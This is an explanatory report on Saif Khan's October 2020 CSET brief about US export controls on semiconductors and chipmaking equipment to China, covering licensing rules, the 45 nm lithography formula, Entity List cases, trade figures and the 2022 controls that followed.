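# Saif Khan's 2020 brief on US semiconductor exports to China

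## What is the brief, and how did US controls on chip exports work in 2020?

Saif M. Khan's *U.S. Semiconductor Exports to China* is an issue brief on the rules that governed sales to China of American computer chips and of the machines, materials and software used to make them. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre in Washington, published it in October 2020. Most of the brief describes the export rules then in force, and the rest compares them with trade and licensing figures, mainly for 2014 to 2019.

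Khan's CSET profile lists two physics degrees, a law degree and a decade as an intellectual property lawyer, part of it at Hewlett-Packard. The brief draws on both physics and law, since some of its findings depend on lens optics and others on the wording of a footnote in a regulation.

Khan wrote the brief as one of a series of CSET papers on chips that began with a memo in December 2019. According to *The Semiconductor Supply Chain*, by Khan, Alexander Mann and Dahlia Peterson (2021), the October 2020 brief covers how export controls apply to the chip industry, and separate policy briefs contain the recommendations. Khan does judge individual measures in the 2020 brief (he writes that one ban on Chinese supercomputing centres "backfired"), but he proposes no policy there.

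### How chips are made, and who supplies the tools

Engineers first decide what a chip should do and lay out its circuits. They use electronic design automation (EDA) software because a modern chip contains billions of components, too many to draw by hand. A factory, or fab, then builds the circuits on a disc of silicon called a wafer, one layer at a time.

Khan and colleagues describe how a plant makes one layer of a chip. A deposition tool adds a film of material, and a light-sensitive coating goes on top. A lithography machine shines light through a patterned plate, and the light dissolves parts of the coating. Etching tools carve the resulting pattern into the film below. Other machines clean and flatten the layer, and the cycle repeats, sometimes dozens of times for one chip. Finally, the plant cuts the wafer into separate chips, tests them and seals them in protective cases. Design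 and fabrication often take place in different companies and different countries. The American firm Advanced Micro Devices (AMD) designs processors and has them made in Taiwan.

Few countries supply the inputs to this process, because the work is expensive and hard to learn. In *Maintaining China's Dependence on Democracies for Advanced Computer Chips*, a Brookings Institution paper, Khan and Carrick Flynn (2020) counted 94 chipmakers with existing or planned capacity at transistor sizes of 180 nanometres (nm) or below, but only three at 5 nm, the most advanced size at the time. A leading fab cost more than $10 billion. Chipmaking equipment accounted for up to 80 percent of the cost of building one, though an endnote also gives an industry estimate of 57 percent. Even fewer companies make that equipment, and only one, the Dutch company ASML, builds the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography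 machines that print the finest patterns. A newcomer would have to match very complex technology without the experienced engineers, most of whom already work for the leading firms.

Khan and colleagues estimate that American firms held 44 percent of the market for fab equipment in 2019, Japanese firms 29 percent, European firms 23 percent and Chinese firms 1 percent. The American share of the EDA software market was 96 percent. The United States contributed 39 percent of the value of the whole supply chain, its allies 53 percent and China 6 percent. Khan and colleagues use the term "chokepoint" for an input that advanced chips require, that only the United States and its allies make, and in which China is weak. Without chokepoints, an export control would achieve little, since the buyer could turn to another seller.

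### From an international list to a licence

Most US controls on chips begin with the Wassenaar Arrangement, a voluntary association of 42 states that keeps a common list of munitions and "dual-use" goods, which have both civilian and military uses. The list names more than 150 semiconductor products and more than 20 types of chipmaking equipment. Its members include the United States, the Netherlands, Japan, Germany, South Korea and Russia. Taiwan cannot join because of its legal status, but it models its control list on Wassenaar's. Each member writes the list into its own regulations, and the arrangement itself does not issue licences or police sales.

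The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs the US Commerce Department's export controls on dual-use goods, administers the Commerce Control List. Each entry on the list has a code and one or more reasons for control, and each reason applies to its own list of countries. Code 3B001, for example, covers chipmaking equipment and is controlled for "national security", which applies to China. Code 3A991 covers various less sensitive chips and is controlled only for "anti-terrorism", which applies to a handful of countries but not to China. An exporter therefore has to work out which code fits the product and whether any of that code's reasons for control apply to the destination country.

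Under list-based controls, an exporter needs a licence to sell a listed technology to any buyer in China, whether a ministry or a private firm. Licensing officers decide case by case at BIS, the State Department or a Defense Department agency, depending on the technology. According to Khan, the Defense Department agency is the most likely of the three to refuse. Officials could therefore block a sale, but historically they approved most applications.

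The list covers technical data and source code as well as physical goods. If an American firm lets a Chinese engineer in California see controlled data or code, the law treats this as an export to China, called a "deemed export", and the firm needs a licence. Engineers with US citizenship or a green card are exempt.

In addition to the list, end-use and end-user controls restrict exports for a particular purpose, such as military use, or to a named buyer, such as the telecoms company Huawei. These controls cover a wider range of goods than the list does, and license applications usually face a presumption of denial, a policy of refusing unless there is a strong reason to approve.

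### What the list covered, and what it left out

Khan lists 24 kinds of equipment, software, chips and materials and records whether selling each to China required a licence. The rows below cover those that matter most for advanced chips and AI.

| Item | Use | Licence required for China in 2020? | Related technical data controlled? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EUV lithography scanners | Printing the finest circuit patterns | Yes | Yes |
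| Etching tools | Carving patterns into a layer | No | No |
| Process-control tools | Inspecting wafers for errors | No | No |
| EDA software | Designing chips | No | No |
| Central processing units (CPUs) | General computing | No | Yes |
| Field-programmable gate arrays (FPGAs) | Chips that users can reconfigure after manufacture | Yes | Yes |
| Graphics processing units (GPUs) | Graphics, and training and running AI systems | No | No |
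| Custom AI chips (ASICs) | Running AI calculations only | Unclear | Unclear |

The row on GPUs matters most for AI, because developers used these chips more than any others to train AI systems. Under the list, American companies could sell them to ordinary Chinese customers without asking permission, though the controls on named buyers still applied.

Khan places GPUs under 3A991, an entry whose ordinary controls do not cover China. AMD classed its own GPUs as "EAR99", the label for goods that fall under US export law but match no entry on the control list. The choice between the two makes no difference to ordinary sales to China, but it matters for sales to military customers. In April 2020 BIS extended its military controls to goods under 3A991, and a product classed as EAR99 would not be covered. Khan concludes that the military controls covered CPUs, FPGAs and custom AI chips "but probably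 not GPUs".

Another reason the status of custom AI chips was uncertain is that the list's language about neural networks was much older than the chips. One entry, present since at least 2003, names "neural network integrated circuits", but Khan thinks officials probably did not read it as covering modern AI chips. Another names "neural computers" and defines them as devices that imitate neurons and whose hardware can adjust the weights and number of their connections. A modern AI chip stores its weights as numbers in memory and multiplies them. Lawyers could disagree about whether that counts as a hardware capability to adjust connections, and Khan does not settle the question.

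According to the brief's summary, the controls "partly cover" CPUs. Exporters needed no licence to sell finished processors to Chinese firms, but they did need one to share the technical data for developing or producing them.

When the brief appeared, BIS was still reviewing controls on emerging and foundational technologies, as the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 required. The technologies under consideration included AI chips and chipmaking equipment.

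### The 45-nanometre limit

The entry for lithography machines shows how much can depend on one number in a technical note. Khan works through the calculation in an endnote.

The rule covered machines able to print a pattern with a "minimum resolvable feature size" of 45 nm or less. It did not leave that size to measurement in a fab. It fixed a formula:

minimum feature size = wavelength of the light × K ÷ numerical aperture

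The numerical aperture describes how wide a cone of light the lens can focus; a wider cone gives finer detail. K stands for the rest of the printing process, and the regulation set it at 0.35. The most advanced machines below EUV are argon fluoride immersion scanners, which use light of 193 nm and improve the focus by putting water between the lens and the wafer. The best of them had a numerical aperture of 1.35. So:

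193 × 0.35 ÷ 1.35 ≈ 50 nm

Because 50 is more than 45, the machine needed no licence under this entry. With K at 0.35, a scanner using the same light would have needed a numerical aperture of about 1.50 to come under the limit, and no machine on the market had that.

Yet fabs used these scanners for chips of every generation from "45 nm" down to "7 nm". The formula describes a single exposure, and a fab can get finer lines by exposing the same layer several times with shifted patterns. The names of chip generations also don't reliably indicate physical size. In 2023 a company complained to BIS that "technology node", the trade's term for a generation, had no consistent technical meaning, and cited double patterning as one source of the confusion. BIS agreed. The 45 nm limit caught none of the immersion scanners used to make chips of the 45 nm generation and beyond, although it appeared to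 cover the tools for all such chips.

In the main text of an April 2020 paper, Khan and Flynn wrote that the United States, Japan and the Netherlands already controlled lithography equipment capable of 45 nm or less, and typically granted export licences for it. They added in an endnote that the control covered all EUV machines but not the "more advanced forms" of immersion equipment, and wrote, "This loophole should be closed." Without the endnote, the main text suggests that the rule was adequate and officials were too lenient. But refusing every licence application would have stopped sales of EUV machines and not of immersion scanners, which needed no licence. If "more advanced forms" means only the better immersion scanners, the endnote understates the gap, because scanners with a smaller numerical aperture score worse than 50 nm and fall even further outside the 45 nm limit. The October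 brief is the more reliable account.

BIS later changed the constant. Its chipmaking-equipment rule in the Federal Register (2023), published that October and effective from 17 November, keeps the limit of 45 nm and the same formula but sets K at 0.25. The same scanner now gives:

193 × 0.25 ÷ 1.35 ≈ 36 nm

That is well inside the limit. Any K below about 0.31 would have brought the best immersion scanner under the controls. With K at 0.25, the controls cover machines that use 193 nm light and have a numerical aperture above about 1.07. A lens working in air cannot exceed 1, so the new constant separates immersion scanners from the older dry ones almost exactly.

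The 2023 rule adds a second test. A scanner is controlled only if it has both a low score on the formula and an overlay of 2.4 nm or less. Overlay is how accurately the scanner lays a new pattern over one it printed earlier. Multiple exposures depend on this accuracy, so the added test better reflects what a fab can do with the machine. The control applies to sales to countries under a US arms embargo, including China.

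### Goods made outside the United States

Most advanced chips come from fabs in Asia, and much of the equipment for making them comes from the Netherlands and Japan. Controls that covered only exports from the United States would miss a lot of this trade. Two general rules extended US controls to sales from one foreign country to another.

Under the *de minimis* rule, a foreign product falls under US export law if controlled American content makes up more than a set share of its value. For sales to China, Khan gives a threshold of 25 percent for uncontrolled chips and controlled memory chips, and zero percent for all other controlled chips. At the 25 percent threshold, a foreign chip worth $100 falls under US export law if it contains $30 of controlled American materials, but not if it contains $20.

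The regulation applies the zero threshold more narrowly than Khan's summary suggests. In the 2019 text of the Export Administration Regulations, the section *De minimis U.S. content* applies it to foreign-made computers above a certain performance level that contain controlled American chips other than memory, when they go to a group of countries that includes China. It also applies to foreign goods with certain military-grade American parts, and to a few other special cases. For most other foreign goods bound for China, the threshold is 25 percent. For example, if controlled American materials made up a tenth of the value of an ordinary commercial FPGA made in Taiwan, Khan's summary would place it under US control, but the text of the regulation would not.

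Khan explains that under the *de minimis* rule, only physical parts and materials built into a product, and software supplied with it, count towards the US share. American design work does not count. In his example, AMD sends CPU designs to Taiwan for fabrication. The designs are controlled technical data, so sending them to Taiwan is itself an export under US rules. But once a Taiwanese fab has turned them into processors, the rule ignores the designs, and the fab's shipments to China stay outside US control however much of the chip's value comes from AMD's engineers. This exclusion is large because American firms do much of the industry's design and foreign fabs do much of its manufacturing. The Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC misread the rule in 2019, when it argued that American intellectual property counted towards the threshold for its chips but American machines did not. Khan points out that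 the rule excludes both.

The foreign direct product rule applies according to how a product was made, regardless of shares of value. *General Prohibition No. 3*, BIS guidance archived in December 2020, describes two ways a foreign item can fall under the rule. The item may be the direct product of American technology or software, or it may come from a plant, or a major component of a plant, built with such technology. In either case the American technology must be sensitive, which generally means the United States controls it for national security reasons. A lithography or deposition machine can be a major component of a plant, which is why Khan writes that the rule "may cover" chips made abroad with highly controlled American equipment.

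Khan was cautious because he found no definition of "direct product" in the regulations and thought a firm judgement difficult in some cases. BIS later defined the term in a table as the immediate product that results directly from the use of the technology or software. The general rule also applied only if the foreign-made item was itself controlled for national security reasons. The United States did not control GPUs or ordinary CPUs for those reasons, so a fab in Taiwan could make them on American machines, from American designs, and ship them to most customers in China without a US licence. In 2020 BIS wrote a broader version of the rule that applied only to Huawei.

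## How far did the controls limit sales to China?

When Khan wrote, Huawei was one of roughly 180 Chinese organisations on the Entity List. BIS can require a licence to sell a listed buyer anything subject to US export law, including goods that are not on the control list. For the six groups of listed buyers that Khan singles out as important to the chip industry, the requirement covered every chip, machine, material and piece of design software from the United States. But a listing did not widen the rules on foreign-made goods, so its effect depended heavily on whether the buyer could get what it needed elsewhere.

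### Fujian Jinhua and Huawei

Fujian Jinhua, a Chinese maker of memory chips, had just built a $6 billion plant and was still installing equipment when BIS listed it in October 2018. The US government alleged that the company had stolen trade secrets from the American memory maker Micron. On the day of the announcement, staff from the American equipment firm Applied Materials "packed up and left". Engineers from KLA-Tencor, Lam Research and the Dutch firm ASML soon did the same, and Fujian Jinhua halted production in early 2019.

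In February 2024 a federal judge in San Francisco acquitted the company of the criminal charges, five years after it had stopped work. The Bureau of Industry and Security does not need a conviction to list a company. Its *Addition of Certain Persons to the Entity List* (2015) gives the standard as "reasonable cause to believe" that an organisation has acted, or may act, against American security or foreign-policy interests.

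Some of the suppliers that withheld their machines may have been legally free to sell them. Executives at Japanese equipment makers, including Tokyo Electron, said they would not supply Chinese firms on the US list. The Japanese government had not told them to refuse, and they believed their machines contained too little American content to fall under US law. They cited fairness to American competitors and feared a backlash if they took over the lost business. Khan suggests that ASML may have left for a practical reason, since a lithography machine is of little use in a fab without deposition, etching and inspection tools. The listing therefore stopped a new fab that depended on American machines, with help from foreign firms.

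Huawei mostly needed finished chips, which many companies sold. BIS added Huawei to the Entity List in May 2019, with a presumption that export licenses would be denied. Several American firms stopped supplying it, but others, such as Intel, which had fabs in Ireland and Israel, found they could keep selling chips they made abroad. *How the United States marched the semiconductor industry into its trade war* (Bown 2020) puts direct exports from the United States at just 5 percent of China's chip imports, far behind those from Taiwan and South Korea. It also cites an American industry study of 5G network equipment, which found that only three of more than 50 critical chip components might have become scarce without American supply.

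The listing hurt more in design software. Synopsys, a leading American supplier, stopped sending updates to Huawei, whose subsidiary HiSilicon designed about a fifth of the chips the company used. China's top design-software firm said it could not fill the gap. But HiSilicon could still have its existing designs made at TSMC in Taiwan.

BIS restricted Huawei's supply of foreign-made chips in two steps. In May 2020 it extended US control to chips that foreign fabs made to Huawei's designs using American equipment. Huawei could still buy chips designed by other companies, so in August BIS extended the rule to any chip from a fab with American equipment. Unlike the general foreign direct product rule, this version covered ordinary phone and computer chips. According to Bown, foreign chipmakers had to choose between their American tools and Huawei's business, and US officials bet that they would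 keep the tools.

Huawei had stockpiled American components for a year before the 2019 ban, which reduced the ban's initial effect. In October 2020, Khan thought Huawei might now run out of chips. The next month Huawei moved to sell part of its smartphone business, which Bown takes as a tacit admission that the limits were having some effect. The American equipment makers' association complained that the May rule had already cost $17 million in sales to customers unrelated to Huawei, a very small sum for an industry that exported about $22 billion in 2018. The association worried more that foreign fabs would start replacing American tools to avoid the risk.

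### The supercomputing centres

Khan cites the 2015 ban on exports to several of China's National Supercomputing Centers as a control that backfired. In his account, BIS acted because a supercomputer called Sunway TaihuLight was being developed with Intel processors. Its builders then used Chinese chips, and it was the world's most powerful supercomputer from 2016 to 2018 anyway.

The official notice does not support this account. In it, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) listed the National University of Defense Technology, a military university, and the supercomputing centres in Changsha, Guangzhou and Tianjin. BIS acted because the university had used American processors to build two older machines, Tianhe-1A and Tianhe-2, which officials believed China was using for nuclear weapons work. TaihuLight was at the Wuxi centre, which BIS did not list until April 2021, in a rule published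 in the Federal Register (2021).

A different organisation built TaihuLight, and it had already used Chinese ShenWei processors in a 2011 supercomputer. When TaihuLight took first place, Feldman (2016) wrote in *China Tops Supercomputer Rankings with New 93-Petaflop Machine* that the embargo probably had not affected the machine's schedule, because it was already due to get ShenWei chips.

Khan also gives two conflicting licence policies for the listed centres, case-by-case review in his table and a presumption of denial in his text. The table is correct, because the 2015 notice sets case-by-case review for all four Chinese organisations and applies the presumption of denial only to seven names in Pakistan and the United Arab Emirates.

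The ban did affect Tianhe-2. According to Feldman, observers had expected it to get new Intel processors and pass 100 petaflops (100 quadrillion calculations a second) well before TaihuLight came online. The university designed its own accelerator chip instead. HPCwire's *China's Tianhe-2A Will Use Proprietary Accelerator, Boast 94 Petaflops Peak* (2017) reports that the upgrade was still unfinished in September 2017, with a planned theoretical peak of about 95 petaflops, roughly double the old machine's. The ban therefore seems to have delayed the centre by more than a year, after which it had a Chinese substitute for the Intel chips.

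A weaker version of Khan's broader point about substitution holds. China was developing its own processors before 2015, but the ban gave it a reason to develop them faster. The computer scientist Jack Dongarra, who helps compile the world ranking, summed up the Chinese attitude after the ban as "Anything but from the US" in a 2016 slide deck, *International HPC Activities*.

In 2019, BIS applied a presumption of denial to the supercomputer maker Sugon, and AMD had to leave a venture in which the two companies had been designing processors since 2016. Observers disagreed about how much know-how had already passed to China. AMD maintained that the designs were not state of the art.

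### Military customers and approved customers

The Entity List applies only to the organisations it names, but the military end-use rules, which BIS expanded in April 2020, can also cover unlisted buyers. These rules apply to any Chinese customer, private or public, that uses a covered item to develop, produce, operate or maintain military goods, and to any organisation whose activities are meant to support such uses.

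A fab can use the same machines to make chips for phone companies and the armed forces. In September 2020 the US government told American equipment firms that they needed licences to supply SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, because it sold chips to the military. BIS added SMIC to the Entity List that December, two months after Khan's brief appeared.

BIS also made some sales easier through its Validated End-User programme. Companies that passed its checks could receive certain controlled goods under one general authorisation, without a licence for each order. Every company on the 2020 list except Boeing and General Electric was in the chip business, including the Chinese operations of the South Korean firms Samsung and SK Hynix and a few Chinese companies. SMIC was a member from 2007 until 2016, when it asked to leave. Khan infers that it was working with the Chinese government, or planned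 to, in a way that would have broken the programme's conditions. In August 2025 BIS announced that it would withdraw the status from Samsung's and SK Hynix's Chinese plants at the end of the year, and the US government then moved both companies to annual licences.

### The trade and licence figures

These restrictions on particular buyers came while trade was rising. Using US Census data, Khan found that exports of American chipmaking equipment to China more than doubled from 2014 to 2019. Chip exports also rose, but exports of chipmaking materials fell.

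Khan charts the equipment series. VerWey (2019) gives dollar totals for the wider market for 2014 and 2018 in *The Health and Competitiveness of the U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment Industry*, a US International Trade Commission staff paper.

| Trade in chipmaking equipment | 2014 | 2018 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| US exports to all countries | $14.5 billion | $22.3 billion | 54% |
| China's imports from all countries | $11.1 billion | $30.6 billion | 176% |
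| South Korea's imports from all countries | $7.7 billion | $16.9 billion | 119% |
| World imports | $51.4 billion | $92.8 billion | 81% |

Khan also reports that over 98 percent of US exports to China in 2019 were not controlled. That figure covers all goods, most of them unrelated to chips, so it shows little about how much the controls restricted the chip industry.

BIS released records of licence applications from 2010 to 2018 under the Freedom of Information Act, and the news site The Information published them. In 2018 American firms filed only seven applications to sell chipmaking equipment to China, and officials approved all seven. That is too few cases for the approval rate to be very informative, but the small number of applications suggests that hardly any American equipment still needed a licence.

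Much of the reason is the decision to lift controls on dry-etching machines, which etch with electrically charged gas. These machines had been on the control list for years, but in February 2015 BIS found that China was making them itself. The Wassenaar members then took them off the common list, and the United States did the same with its own list in September 2016.

The reasoning behind such a decision is that controlling something the buyer can get at home costs the seller money and achieves little. But Chinese firms may make a tool without being able to equip China's fabs with it, and their share of the world market for fab equipment was still tiny in 2019. The change mattered a great deal to American firms because Lam Research alone had about 60 percent of the etching market and Applied Materials ranked third. American companies sold little lithography equipment, the most expensive kind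 that stayed on the list.

The process became somewhat stricter in 2019. BIS refused more export applications than in earlier years, and the average wait for a decision on exports to China rose from four or five weeks to nearly seven.

Deemed-export licensing for foreign engineers in the United States tightened a year earlier. Chinese nationals received 35 percent of approvals in 2018, down from 60 percent over the previous five years. By 2019 some approvals took six to eight months, and the delays reportedly disrupted hundreds of jobs at firms such as Intel and Qualcomm.

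### Did looser controls cause the rise?

In the brief's summary, Khan writes that equipment exports more than doubled "especially owing to fewer U.S. SME being controlled" (SME means chipmaking equipment). He is more careful in the body, where he lists several possible causes, including Chinese stockpiling ahead of future bans, government subsidies for equipment purchases and a rapid build-up of fabs, and says only that looser controls "may have played a role".

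The evidence that looser controls raised exports to China is mainly timing. The United States stopped requiring licences to export etching tools there in September 2016, after which licence applications dropped and exports rose quickly. The rule change almost certainly caused the drop in applications, since firms do not apply for licences they no longer need, but it is harder to tell whether it also caused the rise in exports.

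Officials had been approving most licence applications all along. If an American firm could already get a licence for an etching tool after four or five weeks, removing the requirement saved it time and uncertainty but did not open a closed market. Removing it could have greatly increased sales only if many firms had been giving up sales, either because they expected a refusal or because the delay lost them the order. That is possible, but Khan's data cannot show how many sales were lost this way because, as he notes, the statistics leave them out.

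The growth also extended well beyond American sales to China. South Korea, an ally that faced no comparable controls, more than doubled its equipment imports between 2014 and 2018. In *What's Causing U.S. Semiconductor Equipment Production and Exports to Grow?*, VerWey (2019) attributes the growth in American exports to all countries to demand from East Asian chipmakers, especially memory chip makers. He also cites a growing trade in used machines, which American firms refurbish and sell abroad. He does not mention export controls as a cause.

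China's purchases grew faster than South Korea's. Subsidies and new fabs would explain the difference, but looser controls might also have contributed. China's higher imports from other countries do not rule this out, because the 2015 Wassenaar decision covered Japanese etching tools as well as American ones. Stockpiling is a more likely explanation for the end of the period than for the beginning, since the bans on Fujian Jinhua and Huawei came in late 2018 and 2019. A better test would compare American sales of etching tools with sales of tools whose legal status did not change, in China and in South Korea, before and after 2016, but Khan does not attempt this. On his evidence, Chinese demand probably explains most of the rise, and the word "especially" in his summary is too strong.

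Khan's more modest conclusion holds up well. Until 2018, the controls did little to stop the growth of total equipment sales to China, though they could seriously damage a single company.

### What the figures leave out

US trade statistics leave out a large part of the American chip business. When a US company designs a chip and has it made in Taiwan, a shipment from the Taiwanese fab to China counts as a Taiwanese export, and the design does not appear in the US statistics at all. Design software is also hard to count, especially when customers use it over the internet. According to Bown, more than a third of the US chip industry's revenue came from sales to companies in China, although the United States directly supplied little of what China imported.

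The licence records also have gaps. Their counts do not match those in BIS's published reports, and Khan left out their dollar values because some looked implausible. The records show permissions to export, which may never lead to a delivery. In 2018 SMIC bought an EUV lithography machine from ASML, which said it had the necessary licences. The export licence expired before the machine shipped, and the Dutch government, under American pressure, did not renew it.

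A much larger gap opened in 2026, over AI chips. The United States had restricted sales of the most powerful ones since 2022. BIS had in effect presumed denial of applications for Nvidia's H200 and similar AMD chips, but in January 2026 it began to review them case by case. That November the chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee published normally confidential licence records. According to the committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026), companies had asked to sell 3.4 million AI chips to China, and BIS had approved more than 879,000. Some of the approvals were for Alibaba and Tencent, which the Pentagon designates as Chinese military companies.

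The tables, dated May 2026, are labelled "Approved, not shipped", according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026). Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent each had approval for 75,000 Nvidia chips. Far fewer chips were delivered because Beijing, which wants Chinese companies to depend less on American technology, restricted imports. In November several large Chinese internet companies had received about 10,000 H200s each, and around 600,000 were sitting in Hong Kong, as AsiaOne reported in *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

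Meanwhile, the head of BIS pressed his staff to approve H200 exports to China, sometimes over the objections of other departments, according to a report by The Information that Stanciuc (2026) relays in *Nvidia H200 sales to China were fast-tracked by a top US official*. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the H200's product family to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October. On 17 November its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company was no longer shipping them and gave no reason.

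## What did Khan recommend, and how much of it became policy in October 2022?

Khan made his policy proposals in two other papers, one published six months before the October 2020 brief and the other three months after it. China was then planning to spend $150 billion on its chip industry over ten years, and most of the early money went to fabs that ran on imported machines. Khan thought this gave the countries that supplied the machines leverage, because they could decide how far the fabs advanced.

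### Sell the chips, withhold the machines

In the April 2020 paper, Khan and Flynn recommended that the United States, Japan and the Netherlands stop selling China the machines for making advanced chips but keep selling it the chips. Without the machines, Chinese fabs could not reach the leading edge, and Chinese companies would have to keep importing advanced chips. The exporting governments could then refuse chips to the Chinese military and surveillance services while supplying ordinary businesses, but they would lose this control if China made its own advanced chips.

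Khan and Flynn wanted chip exports for peaceful commercial use to continue, partly because their plan depended on those sales. If the allies cut off ordinary Chinese buyers too, those buyers would turn to Chinese fabs, giving the fabs the business they needed to improve.

Khan expected equipment makers to lose little in the long run. The world needs roughly the same number of chips wherever they are made, so if China built fewer fabs, Taiwan, South Korea and the United States would build more and buy the machines. In the short run, equipment makers would lose the orders that Chinese subsidies paid for. State support at SMIC was worth more than 40 percent of its revenue, compared with about 1 to 3 percent at Intel, Samsung and TSMC.

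Khan and Flynn estimated that their controls could cut Chinese firms' share of world fab capacity from 15.2 percent to 10.6 percent, or from 3 percent to 0.2 percent when more advanced chips are given more weight. They calculated this by removing all Chinese-owned capacity at 45 nm and below. The estimate is for a point when China's imported machines have worn out and China can neither replace them nor build its own, which they expected to happen only gradually.

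### The January 2021 options

Khan (2021), in *Securing Semiconductor Supply Chains*, arranged the possible controls under three goals, to be taken in order:

1. Slow the building of advanced fabs in China, by withholding machines, materials and the software that links chip designs to a particular fab.
2. If that fails or proves politically impossible, slow the improvement of Chinese chip design, by withholding design software and licensed designs.
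3. Once China depends on imports, control which Chinese buyers can get advanced chips.

He treated the design controls as a backup because they could hurt American software firms and because Chinese designers could pirate the software.

Among the machines, Khan gave priority to lithography, both EUV and the argon fluoride immersion scanners that the 45 nm rule had missed. Each scanner suits particular generations of chips, so officials can choose which generations to restrict. A fab that cannot get the scanner also has no reason to buy the etching and deposition tools that go with it. But the United States did not make these scanners, so the Netherlands and Japan had to agree to restrict them. Khan saw two reasons for Washington to restrict American tools as well, which were to guard against a Chinese breakthrough in lithography and to show the allies that the United States was giving up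 sales of its own.

He also compared four levels at which controls could start.

| Controls apply at and below | Cost of chips outside the controls, compared with 5 nm chips | Projected Chinese equipment market affected in 2021 | Khan's assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 nm | 25 times | $9.6 billion | Moderately effective in the near term, since China already had many such machines |
| 28 nm | 13 times | $7.5 billion | Highly effective in at least the near term |
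| 16 nm | 5 times | $1.1 billion | Highly effective in the medium or long term |
| 5 nm | Less than 2 times | None | Highly effective in the long term, but perhaps too narrow to matter much |

In April 2020, Khan and Flynn had put 45 nm first among the possible thresholds for export controls. In the later brief, Khan called 45 nm the boldest choice and thought a threshold of 28 or 16 nm would stay effective for longer.

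Khan recommended a presumption of denial for export licenses to Chinese fabs, with Congress overseeing how officials applied it. The existing case-by-case reviews blocked few exports but still lost American firms business, because customers who feared a delay or a refusal could buy elsewhere. A lenient policy could therefore hurt sales nearly as much as a strict one, with almost no security benefit.

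Oversight matters because BIS can still approve licenses under a presumption of denial. BIS had applied one to Huawei since 2019. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025), BIS still reportedly licensed more than $100 billion of exports to Huawei and SMIC between November 2020 and April 2021.

Khan was much more permissive about chips themselves. He recommended denying them to the Chinese state, supercomputing centres, human-rights violators and firms working with the military, but allowing sales for civilian use. He also proposed that governments monitor sales of AI chips and large purchases of cloud computing. He warned, however, that broad chip controls could "severely and irreparably harm the U.S. semiconductor industry". Equipment makers could sell to fabs that moved to other countries, while chip companies would permanently lose their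 Chinese customers. Private Chinese buyers spent hundreds of billions of dollars a year on American and allied chips, far more than the roughly $15 billion a year that the Chinese government gave its own chip industry.

### From Georgetown to the White House

CSET opened in 2019 with a $55 million grant from Open Philanthropy, a foundation whose causes include reducing the risks of advanced AI. Its first director was Jason Matheny, a former head of the US intelligence agencies' research arm. The Wire China, which interviewed more than two dozen current and former officials in 2025, reports that Khan, Ben Buchanan and Tarun Chhabra co-wrote CSET papers calling for tighter control of chips and chipmaking machines. Chris McGuire led research at the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress had set up and which recommended export controls on China in 2021. Gregory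 Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), another Washington think tank, told the magazine that CSET and the commission were the two most influential outside institutions on the question.

By the end of 2021, all five men had joined the Biden administration. Khan became director for technology and national security at the National Security Council (NSC), the president's foreign-policy staff. According to his profile (*Saif Khan*) at the Institute for Progress, the think tank where he now works, he was also the Commerce Secretary's principal adviser on AI policy and a senior adviser to the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party.

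The Wire China reports that officials had instructions to start work on equipment controls as early as the presidential transition. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) says the NSC's technology staff settled their approach in an internal strategy paper in the summer of 2021 and had a first set of controls ready late that year. Arguments between departments then delayed the rules until October 2022.

Several former officials described Chhabra as a key architect of the policy, and The Wire China says Khan "helped design" the controls. These accounts credit CSET's people and proposals but do not single out the October 2020 brief. They also rely heavily on participants' recollections, and Carnegie warns that its interviewees may have exaggerated their roles. CSET was not the only influence. McGuire said the first Trump administration had already shown that the legal tools existed, as with its 2020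 rules on Huawei.

### What the October 2022 controls adopted

Khan had recommended most of the measures in the US rules of 7 October 2022. The rules added advanced chips and certain chipmaking machines to the control list and applied a presumption of denial to sales to China. They also used the foreign direct product rule to cover chips made in other countries. For logic chips, which do calculations, the equipment controls started at the 14 and 16 nm generations, close to one of the two levels Khan preferred.

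Khan did not recommend a general ban on advanced AI chips. In August 2022, officials told Nvidia that it needed licences to sell China its A100 and H100, the leading chips for training AI. CSIS's *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI* says the new restrictions blocked Nvidia and AMD from selling their high-end AI chips to China. The ban covered every buyer in the country, civilian or military, which closed the gap that had left GPUs largely uncontrolled in 2020.

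Officials had two reasons to go further than Khan recommended. Carnegie reports that NSC staff believed AI capabilities would keep growing with computing power, so a small restriction early on would have large effects later. Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, said in September 2022 that a lead of a couple of generations was no longer enough and that the United States needed "as large of a lead as possible". Officials also had trouble telling civilian buyers from military ones, which Khan's narrower plan required them to do. The Congressional Research Service notes that Chinese policy deliberately mixes the two and that BIS has struggled to inspect buyers in China.

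Washington also acted before its allies had agreed, although Khan had written that all the producing countries should apply such controls together or not at all. Talks with Japan and the Netherlands were moving slowly, and officials wanted to act before Chinese companies could buy the H100. Alan Estevez, then head of BIS, called the American rules a "down payment" that showed the United States had "skin in the game". Khan had used the same phrase in 2021 when he argued that restricting American tools would encourage the Dutch and Japanese to restrict theirs. Acting first partly worked. Both governments agreed in January 2023 to follow, but their rules remained looser than the American ones.

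Controls on immersion scanners, one of Khan's two priorities in lithography, took longer. A month before BIS revised the 45 nm formula in October 2023, Huawei released a phone with a 7 nm processor from SMIC. CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* explains that SMIC made the processor with older lithography machines and multiple exposures, and treats it as a sign that Washington had underestimated China. Khan and Flynn had been more accurate in 2020, when they wrote that Chinese fabs could reach 7 nm without EUV but go no further.

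The 2020 estimate projected that Chinese fabs would shrink under a cut-off at 45 nm, but no government imposed one. Chinese fabs have instead advanced since 2020, when SMIC's best process was 14 nm. Because the cut-off never happened, SMIC's progress doesn't show whether the estimate was right.

### Did the chip ban damage American industry?

Nvidia's sales do not support Khan's warning. According to The Wire China, the company's revenue from China almost tripled between 2022 and 2024, while China's share of its total revenue fell from 21 percent to 13 percent. Those figures imply that total revenue grew nearly fivefold.

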